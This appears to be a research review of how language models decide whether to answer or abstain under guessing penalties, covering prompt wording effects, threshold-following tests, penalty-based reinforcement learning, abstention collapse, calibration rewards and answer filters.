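In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right when it had to choose. When they added an option to abstain and urged caution, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. With a penalty of L = 1 for each wrong answer, this caution would have lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions. With L = 3, it would have raised the score from −45 to −10, which is still below the 0 that a model would score by abstaining on everything.

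### One line matters more than the threshold

Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) on short factual questions, such as quiz questions. Each model had three checkpoints, or versions saved at different stages of post-training, making 12 in all. In the prompt, Moon told each model to abstain if its probability of being right was below t and offered a credit of t for abstaining, which is the version of the penalty that gives credit for blanks.

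Moon then repeated the test with one more line in the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of 500 questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

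That result would be weak evidence by itself, because models that already abstain on 93% of questions have little room to abstain more. But without the line they had plenty of room, and the higher threshold lowered their abstention by 5.5 points. Moon also tested eight other open models, including four that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place. Raising t increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

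Other changes of wording also had large effects. At t = 0.75, the checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt described the rule as a 3-point penalty, and they abstained on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the threshold. When Moon dropped the scoring rule and just told the checkpoints to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they abstained on 55%.

The extra line names a way to abstain and forbids any other kind of reply. Naming a way to abstain probably matters more, because a request to keep replies short lowered abstention to 9%, while plain permission to say "I don't know" raised it.

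The 20% also depends on what counts as abstaining. Moon's main grader, another language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it never committed to an answer, even if it didn't openly decline. For three of the four model families, nearly all the abstentions without the extra line were noncommittal replies with no open refusal. A stricter grader that checked for an open refusal in the first sentence found almost none.

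Better-known models are also sensitive to wording. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions about mostly obscure facts. Each model answered at least 96% of the questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. When the prompt invited them to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70%, and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

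Kumaran and colleagues had the same problem with Gemma 3 27B. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain most at a threshold of 100%. Their Gemma results therefore show what the model can do with a carefully chosen prompt, and it may do much less with an examiner's standard one.

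### Inconsistent decisions

Researchers can show that a model is breaking the rule without knowing how confident it is. Suppose it abstains on a question when t is 0.5 but answers the same question when t is 0.9. Under the rule, abstaining implies confidence below 50% and answering implies confidence above 90%, so no single confidence level fits both decisions. The test works even for badly calibrated models, because a consistently overconfident model that followed the rule would still not start answering as the threshold rose.

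Moon asked each question at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the extra line. The checkpoints made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of the questions, ranging from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3.

Some of these reversals could have more innocent explanations. A different threshold in the prompt might change the model's estimate of its chances of being right, and a decision that is nearly a toss-up might flip by chance. Either would still be a problem for an examiner who needs the model to follow the rule.

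Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because a model that ignored the threshold and made the same decision every time would pass perfectly. With the extra line, no checkpoint was inconsistent on more than 7.6% of questions, mainly because a model that nearly always abstains has few chances to contradict itself.

### Can models apply a threshold?

Moon also ran a test in which the model didn't have to estimate whether its answer was right. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, the probability that this answer was right, and the scoring rule. The model then had to choose whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should answer at both values of t.

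Moon measured how much the tendency to answer fell between these two thresholds when the decision should change, and subtracted the fall when it shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. A model with the right thresholds can also score low, getting 0.22 if its decisions shift gradually around them and 0.05 if they shift more gradually still. But Moon also estimated the stated probability at which each checkpoint switched to answering. Where the estimate was usable, this cutoff moved too little as t rose, or in the wrong direction.

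The final version of OLMo 3 did somewhat better than average. Its cutoff, the stated probability at which it was as likely to answer as to abstain, was 55% when t was 0.5 and 68% when t was 0.9. The cutoff moved in the right direction, but only about a third as far as it should have.

The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints seem to have relied only partly on the probability stated in the prompt. They gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer, so their results don't isolate the ability to apply a threshold. The OLMo 3 checkpoints relied almost entirely on the stated probability and still responded weakly, which is better evidence that the difficulty was in applying the threshold.

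The models responded more strongly when Moon removed the question and answer and described only an abstract quiz. The average rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had reported a much larger gap of this kind in six 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its most extreme test, a right answer to a graduate-level science question earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the questions. When the same payoffs were presented as a gamble with four choices and no question, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently infer the best strategy from the payoffs, but usually failed to do so while also trying to solve a hard problem.

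This suggests splitting the task into steps. Wu and colleagues used one prompt to get an answer, a second to ask how likely that answer was to be right, and a third to ask whether to give it under the stated payoffs. The table shows average points per question on medical exams (MedQA), college subjects (MMLU) and graduate science (GPQA), with a penalty of L = 8.

| | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
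| Penalty not mentioned | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Penalty stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Penalty stated, three prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Stating the penalty hardly helped by itself. Splitting the task into three steps, each with its own prompt, helped a lot, though on two of the three tests the models still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt brought no consistent improvement. The models were far more likely to write out the expected-value calculation when the decision whether to answer had its own prompt.

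o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, also needed the three prompts. On GPQA with L = 8, o3-mini scored −1.69 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, −1.74 when it did, and −0.52 with the three prompts.

The models also refused some questions when they should have guessed, as many human test-takers do. Wu and colleagues tried penalties of 1/4 and 1/8 on these four-option questions, which are light enough that even a blind guess would gain points on average. Stating these penalties slightly lowered the average score on all three tests. The researchers recommend not offering a refusal option when the penalty is so small.

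### Do models use their own confidence?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the prompt, they stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and asked for a confidence figure with the answer.

The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But their abstention rates barely changed either. With a penalty of 100, an answer is worth giving only at more than 99% confidence, yet the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

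Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves by discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). They gave 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini-3-Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17.

All ten models improved on this test, but none scored above 0, so each would have done better by never answering. When scores are that low, almost anything that makes a model abstain more will raise them, which makes these gains less impressive. The results on GPQA are more convincing, because GPT-5-mini's average score over all the penalties rose from 0.25 to 0.32, compared with 0 for always abstaining.

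Stated confidence was also far too high on the harder test. Gemini-3-Flash reported 89% confidence on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 50 percentage points. A model like this fails two of Moon's requirements, because it doesn't apply the threshold and would still answer too often if it did.

Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence that models use an internal sense of confidence. They found a pattern in Gemma's internal activity that differed between questions on which it was more and less confident, then strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model was answering. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest setting and 7.0% at the highest. Because the researchers changed the pattern directly, this is good evidence that it helps determine whether Gemma abstains.

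The signal poorly predicted which answers were right. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 53.7% at the boldest setting to 59.2% at the most cautious, where it left most questions unanswered.

To test whether the 12 checkpoints abstained on the right questions, Moon showed each one its answers again in a new conversation and asked it to assess whether each was true. On average, the checkpoints withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than if they had abstained equally often on the questions with the lowest self-assessments. But the difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more and changed with the grading method, so Moon treats the result as fragile.

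The self-assessments were more useful when Moon converted them into calibrated probabilities and had a program apply the threshold. At t = 0.5, the models answered 46% of the questions under this method and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, they answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. With L = 1, the average score is about 0.18 points per question with the program and 0.05 with the prompt.

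At t = 0.75 there was no clear difference. The program also has to be calibrated on questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. When Moon calibrated it on general quiz questions and applied it at t = 0.75 to a set that included many obscure facts, it scored below the always-abstain baseline.

### Does the size of the stakes matter?

Studies differ on how much models respond to the numbers in the rule. Wang and colleagues found that abstention barely changed with those numbers, but Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o abstained more as they raised its threshold from 0% to 100%.

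The prompts may explain part of this. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly and told the model to estimate its chance of being right and compare it with the threshold. Wang and colleagues stated only the points, so the models had to work out the threshold. But Moon also stated the threshold directly and found that the smaller models barely responded to it, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation.

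GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. At a threshold of only 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident. Moon reports from the same study that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. A model following the rule would have answered all of these questions, because each had four options and the best of four is always at least 25% likely.

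Zong and colleagues varied the payoffs for GPT-5 mini, including some far more extreme than an examiner would use. In the table below, the fourth column shows the minimum confidence that would justify answering, and the last column shows the share of the model's answers that were wrong.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 41.8% |
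| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never worth answering | 28.5% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have stopped the model from giving any answer it wasn't almost certain of, but the error rate barely changed. Only the 40-point reward for saying "I don't know" made a clear difference. Even then, the model gave about two thirds of the answers it could get right, earning 1 point for each instead of 40.

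This looks inconsistent with Moon's results, because t in Moon's prompts was also a reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. The range of rewards may matter too, since Moon never offered more for abstaining than for a right answer, while Zong and colleagues offered 40 times as much.

Instructions without numbers affected GPT-5 mini more than the hundredfold penalty did. Zong and colleagues kept the payoffs in the first row and added five general principles about honesty, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. The model then answered 56% of the questions, down from 68%, and 36% of its answers were wrong, down from 42%. When they also removed the request for a confidence figure, it answered only 25% of the questions. The model evidently responded to the general tone and format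 of the prompt, and only loosely to the expected score.

### The strongest models

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time, as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states a penalty. A later test by Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to the penalty. Moon reports that four frontier models abstained more on SimpleQA as t rose. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, where the penalties for a wrong answer were 3 and 9 points, all four scored fewer points per question than they would have by always abstaining.

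| | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

Gemini 3 Pro nearly broke even at t = 0.75, so almost 75% of its answers must have been right, but it had the worst score of the four at t = 0.9. We can't tell from the scores whether these models were trying to follow the rule but overestimated their chances, or raised their standards too little.

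Moon ran the final versions of the four small models on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. OLMo 3 scored −0.36 at t = 0.75 and −1.17 at t = 0.9, close to the frontier models. At t = 0.75, it abstained on 88% of the questions and got all 24 of its answers wrong. The frontier models were tested with different questions and graders, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the result shows how a model that knows very little can get a respectable score under a heavy penalty by rarely answering.

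A model can also score well without adjusting to the threshold. OLMo 2 32B, one of the larger models Moon tested, scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75, which implies that about 88% of its answers were right. But it abstained on 40% of the questions at t = 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9.

Moon's figures for the small models are therefore a poor guide to how a frontier model will behave. The four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, and in three model families the larger model responded more strongly when the prompt supplied the probability. Each requirement still needs to be checked separately for a frontier model. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 in the test with supplied probabilities, far above the small models' 0.037. But with the "I abstain" line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points.

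Longer reasoning might help a model to estimate its chances of being right and apply the threshold in a single reply, but there is little evidence so far. OLMo 3 Think, a reasoning model, abstained on 35% of questions at t = 0.75 and 38% at t = 0.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 100 questions. None of these experiments included the models that led AA-Omniscience in November 2026, such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's low error rate on that benchmark suggests that it is better at recognising what it doesn't know, but a test with one fixed penalty can't show whether the model would behave differently under another.

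## What happens when a guessing penalty becomes a training reward?

Most models respond only weakly to a penalty stated in the prompt, so researchers have tried building the penalty into training. In reinforcement learning, a program samples replies from a model, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely. Many current methods sample several replies to the same question and make a reply more likely only if its reward is above the group's average.

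Suppose the program samples eight replies to a hard question. Seven are wrong answers and one is "I don't know".

| | Each wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Difference from the average (0) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward with L = 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Difference from the average (−7/8) | −1/8 | +7/8 |

The model learns nothing from a correctness reward here, because all eight replies receive the same reward. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question and similar ones.

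The same penalty discourages abstention on easy questions. If five of the eight replies are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is 3/8. The abstention scores 0, which is now below average, so training makes it less likely. In principle, one simple reward can teach a model to abstain only on questions it usually gets wrong.

### Training with a one-point penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from CRAG, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They also trained copies with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which gives the same incentives as rewarding correctness alone. The table shows Llama's results on CRAG's test questions when it could read retrieved documents. R-Tuning is an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know"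 to questions it never got right in repeated attempts.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Two rewards | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three rewards | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

The last two rows differ only in the reward for abstaining. Without a separate reward for it, the model almost stopped abstaining, which is good evidence that correctness rewards can teach a model to guess. The copy trained with the separate reward gave slightly fewer right answers and about half as many wrong ones, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is above about 0.18 points.

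Wei and colleagues also found that abstention rose during training in groups where all the other replies were wrong, and fell in groups that included a right answer, as we would expect from the eight-reply example.

The gains carried over to three other sets of factual questions, but they were not always large enough to lift the models above 0, the score for always abstaining. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, both models scored slightly below 0 even after training and with retrieved documents.

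Wei and colleagues tried adding or subtracting half a point for abstaining, and concluded that a reward of 0 worked best. That conclusion depends on their test, which used the same penalty of 1 for wrong answers as the training. With half a point for abstaining, the break-even confidence in training is 75%, the same as for L = 3. If we rescore their results with L = 3, the model trained with that half point comes first, with about 3 points per 100 questions, compared with −2 for the model trained with a reward of 0. Developers should therefore choose the training reward according to how harmful errors are in use.

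### Heavier penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on hard competition mathematics problems, each with a different penalty. The last two columns of the table give the rescored results in points per 100 problems.

| L in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if L = 1 | Score if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 77 | −26 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 81 | 25 |
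| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80 | 25 |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 77 | 30 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The one-point penalty was a good tradeoff because it removed almost half of the errors and less than one right answer per 100 problems. Compared with no penalty, the ten-point penalty removed about three right answers for every error it removed, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful.

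Training a model for every possible penalty would be impractical, so the researchers also trained one model with a penalty that varied between problems and was stated in the prompt. This model abstained more as the penalty rose, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A copy trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the varying penalties, did slightly better overall than the varying-penalty model.

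Training might stall at this point because a model that ignores the stated penalty still receives rewards that average out as if the penalty were always 3.6. It can score fairly well by learning one fixed level of caution, and would have to learn a more complicated rule to score higher. Moon reports that Wu, Liu and colleagues, whose Brier-based training reward appeared earlier, also tried stating the threshold during training and found that decisions didn't adapt to it.

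### Collapse into abstention

A penalty can also teach a model to stop answering altogether. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions right and can't tell which ones. With L = 1, it averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points per question by answering and 0 by abstaining, so training pushes it to abstain on everything.

This is the best strategy for a model that knows so little about its own errors, but it leaves the model with little to learn from. If the model answers only 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight replies contain no answer. Every reply in those groups earns 0, so the model learns nothing from them, even if it could have learned to recognise the questions it gets right.

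Models can also learn to abstain on questions they usually get right, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of the training questions and 20% of the time on the other half. With a penalty of L = 4 for a wrong answer, answering gains an average of 0.75 points on the easy half and loses 3 on the hard half. A model that made each decision separately would learn to answer the easy questions. But a model's decisions depend on many of the same parameters, so training on one question affects how it responds to others. If the model first learns a general reluctance to answer, the losses on the hard questions outweigh the gains on the easy ones, and it becomes reluctant to answer either kind.

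Developers often add a term to the reward, known as a KL penalty, that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty fails to pull a collapsing model back. If a is the probability of answering, the push from the reward and the pull of the KL penalty are both multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand, so both become about 250 times weaker.

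They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard quiz questions where answering everything would lose points overall. On 500 new questions that the model could usually answer correctly, its median probability of attempting an answer was essentially 100% before training. Within ten training steps, it fell to at most 0.8% in all three runs. The model had not forgotten the answers, since it still got 94% to 97% of attempts right when the researchers made it answer.

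In a second version, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The model kept answering the easy ones, which is strong evidence that losses on the hard questions had made it stop answering.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, also collapsed within ten steps. It kept abstaining for roughly 6,000 more steps, then began answering many of the easy questions again. So collapse isn't always permanent, but few developers would keep training that long in the hope of a recovery. They might not even notice the collapse, because the average reward rises from a negative number to 0 as it happens, which looks like progress on a training chart.

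*Honesty over Accuracy* reports similar behaviour in Qwen3-1.7B, trained on logic puzzles with penalties L from 0 to 20. With L = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. With L = 10, its abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% about a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 10% by the end. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't test the explanation of why it fails, but they show a model becoming too cautious before it learns which puzzles it can solve.

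TruthRL avoided collapse, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering scored higher on average than abstaining. Llama's starting score of 5.3 with retrieved documents is consistent with that explanation. Qwen's results fit it less well, because without documents Qwen scored −17.4 on the CRAG test before training, yet the trained version answered about a third of the questions and scored 16.2.

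### How the training method can change the penalty

Some methods divide each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the size of the adjustments stable, but it can cancel the penalty the developer chose.

Suppose a model has become so cautious that seven of its eight replies are "I don't know", and the penalty L is 9. If the one answer it gives is right, it earns 1 and the group average is 1/8. If it's wrong, it earns −9 and the average is −9/8. After the average is subtracted and the result is divided by the standard deviation, a right answer counts as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65. The two have equal weight, although the wrong answer was supposed to count nine times as heavily. The model will therefore learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, even though the penalty sets the break-even confidence at 90%. TruthRL's penalty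 of 1 already has a break-even confidence of 50%, so the division doesn't change its threshold.

Subtracting the average can cause a different problem by cancelling out the effect of the threshold t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* gives a right answer a reward of 1 − t and a wrong one −t. Raising t from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.4 to 0.1 and for a wrong one from −0.6 to −0.9. Both fall by 0.3, so if all eight replies in a group are answers, the average also falls by 0.3 and the differences from it stay the same. The model can therefore learn about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

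### Rewarding accurate confidence

One way to avoid collapse is to make the model answer every question during training and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called RLCR, in which the reward is correctness minus the Brier loss. The Brier loss averages over guessing penalties, so the developer doesn't have to choose one before training.

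They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. They compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, and with a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The table's calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last two columns are averages over six other tests.

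| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness reward, second model judges confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR made the model much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tests, correctness training worsened calibration, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. The remaining error of 21 points is still large for applying a 90% threshold.

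Part of the improvement came from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty in writing before giving a confidence figure. But adding that request to the model trained on correctness reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points. RLCR without the analysis had an error of 9 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

To decide when to abstain, a model needs confidence reports that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 62% of the time and reports 62% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't separate the two. Researchers measure this separation by how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 50% expected by chance. On HotpotQA, RLCR reached 69% and the second model 66%. On mathematics, the second model did better, with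 78% against 67%. RLCR caught up on mathematics after some preliminary fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on other subjects by about 7 percentage points.

Che and colleagues found a weakness in giving correctness and calibration equal weight. If a model is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence, its expected reward under RLCR is p². Improving from 0% to 10% on a hard question therefore adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, while improving from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. They recommend giving correctness more weight. If a right answer scores 2 before the Brier loss is subtracted, the expected reward is p + p², and improving from 0% to 10% adds 0.11.

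They trained the 1.5B model this way on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. It became confident enough to answer about 80% of the questions, up from 47%. They read its confidence from its internal activity, so the result doesn't show that the model could have stated it in words.

### Training on examples of good decisions

Moon trained the released version of OLMo 3 7B without rewards, on examples of when to answer and when to abstain. The examples covered about 2,300 quiz questions, and the prompt stated a threshold of either 50% or 90%. The trained model should have answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds not used in training.

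| Stated threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the training examples? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Questions answered | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The model answered fewer questions at the 30% threshold than at 50%, when it should have answered more. How often it answered also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions the model answered at the 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 90%.

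Training with four thresholds instead of two helped. The model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and it scored better than always abstaining at two thresholds it had not seen, 40% and 60%. At 75% it was still no better than abstaining, and it still answered nearly everything when asked for short replies. It also failed a test that Moon had set in advance, because its decisions at the unseen thresholds fit the rule for a neighbouring threshold at least as well as the intended rule. This was a single training run, and it used more examples as well as more thresholds, so it's unclear which of the two helped.

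Moon also tried training OLMo 3 to state accurate confidence. Two of the three trained copies reported 29% for nearly every answer, so their confidence was useless for choosing between answers. Both kinds of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 75% threshold, the copy trained to decide whether to answer scored 0.09 points per question, and filtering answers by the trained confidence scored 0.07. The untrained model scored −0.05. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

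### Filtering answers afterwards

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and decide in a separate step which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* compares this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. The simplest filter, like Moon's program, withheld any answer whose calibrated self-assessment did not exceed the threshold. The researchers also trained a selector, a modified copy of the model that learned from 8,000 marked answers to predict whether an answer was right.

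They tested four kinds of reinforcement learning, which differed in the number of replies compared, the thresholds shown for each question, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold. The table shows averages over two thresholds not used in that training, 65% and 85%. Scores are in points per question, with 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one.

| | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, among answers | Score | NQ-Open: score |
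|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best kind of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the selector answered more questions than the simple filter and made fewer errors. The averages slightly overstate the difference in coverage because, at the 85% threshold, the simple filter let through only 2 of 2,000 answers, while the selector let through about a fifth. At 65%, the two answered almost the same number of questions, but the selector's share of wrong answers was 16%, compared with the filter's 23%, which shows a real improvement in choosing between answers.

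The four kinds of reinforcement learning did not differ consistently. For example, matching the penalty to the stated threshold helped in two training runs and hurt in the third. All four did far better than the untrained model with a threshold in its prompt, so the training did teach some caution. Earlier in the project, a version of the same model trained with penalties scored 0.17 points more per question on TriviaQA than one trained only on correctness.

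On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, every method scored lower than abstaining on every question would have. At the 85% threshold, about a third of the answers the selector let through were marked wrong, more than twice the 15% error rate at which answering breaks even with abstaining. The researchers had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were too high for NQ-Open.

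Strict marking explains part of this. The program accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A person reviewed 62 of the answers it had marked wrong and found that 40 were correct, though the 62 weren't a random sample. Correcting those marks raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, close enough to 0 that it may have broken even.

Moon's filter also performed worse when the questions changed, especially when they became harder. When calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to the more obscure questions of PopQA, it let through 29% of answers and scored below the always-abstain baseline. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it withheld too many answers, but at a 50% threshold it still beat a prompt that offered "I abstain" as a reply. Developers who can't calibrate on the kind of questions their model will face should therefore prefer harder ones.

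### Direct comparisons

On mathematics, training the answering model for the penalty worked best. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model with RLCR and withheld its answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. With a penalty of L = 1, this model scored about 80 points per 100 problems, compared with 81 for a copy trained for that penalty. With L = 10, it scored 17, compared with 35 for the copy trained for that penalty.

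The RLCR model lost most of its points by being too cautious. At a threshold of 83%, it answered 87% of the problems. At 91%, it answered only 45% and withheld many correct answers. Models tend to state round numbers, and a confidence of 90% would fall just below the 91% threshold, so a finer confidence scale might recover some of the loss.

On factual questions, the order was reversed. The selector beat all four kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, and Moon's filter beat the OLMo 3 model trained on two thresholds.

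The amount of training may explain some of this. Each reinforcement-learning run on Qwen3-14B used about 12,000 sampled replies, while the mathematics runs each used more than 200,000. The type of question probably matters too. A model working on a mathematics problem can learn when to keep searching for a solution and when to give up, and it can't learn this from a filter. But if a model has never encountered somebody's birthday, thinking for longer won't help it answer.

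Filters are faster to adapt. The three selector runs took under two hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs, although a filter adds a step to every answer once the model is in use. A developer can also change the threshold without retraining. At the 75% threshold, Moon's filter for OLMo 3 scored below 0 when calibrated on 100 marked answers and above 0 when calibrated on 200. Using all 2,540 raised the score only slightly more.

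## How should a penalty for a model evaluation be set and reported?

Most questions that people ask a language model have no list of options, so an evaluator can't use the formula-scoring penalty. The obvious alternative is to base the penalty L on how much harm an error does and how much a right answer is worth.

### Choosing L from costs

The gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one should both be measured relative to abstaining. If a right answer is worth G more than abstaining and a wrong answer is worth H less, then the penalty is L = H/G and the break-even confidence is t = H/(G + H).

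Suppose a nurse asks a model for the maximum dose of a drug. If the model abstains, she phones a pharmacist, so a right answer saves her a ten-minute call. If a wrong answer does, on average, as much harm as losing 15 hours, L is 90, and the model should answer only when it is about 99% sure. A prescribing system that catches nine out of ten wrong doses would lower L to about 9 and the threshold to 90%.

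A low penalty suits a programmer brainstorming possible causes of a crash. If a good suggestion saves five minutes and a bad one wastes five seconds, L is 1/60. The model should then offer any cause that is more than about 1.6% likely.

Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. In his version, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a rejection. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should answer when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80% and corresponds to L = 4. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold p is on, so the system should answer at both 88% and 96%.

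Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off.

The harm from wrong answers is also hard to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but calls this impractical because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. A general benchmark serves both the nurse and the programmer, and no single L can be right for both.

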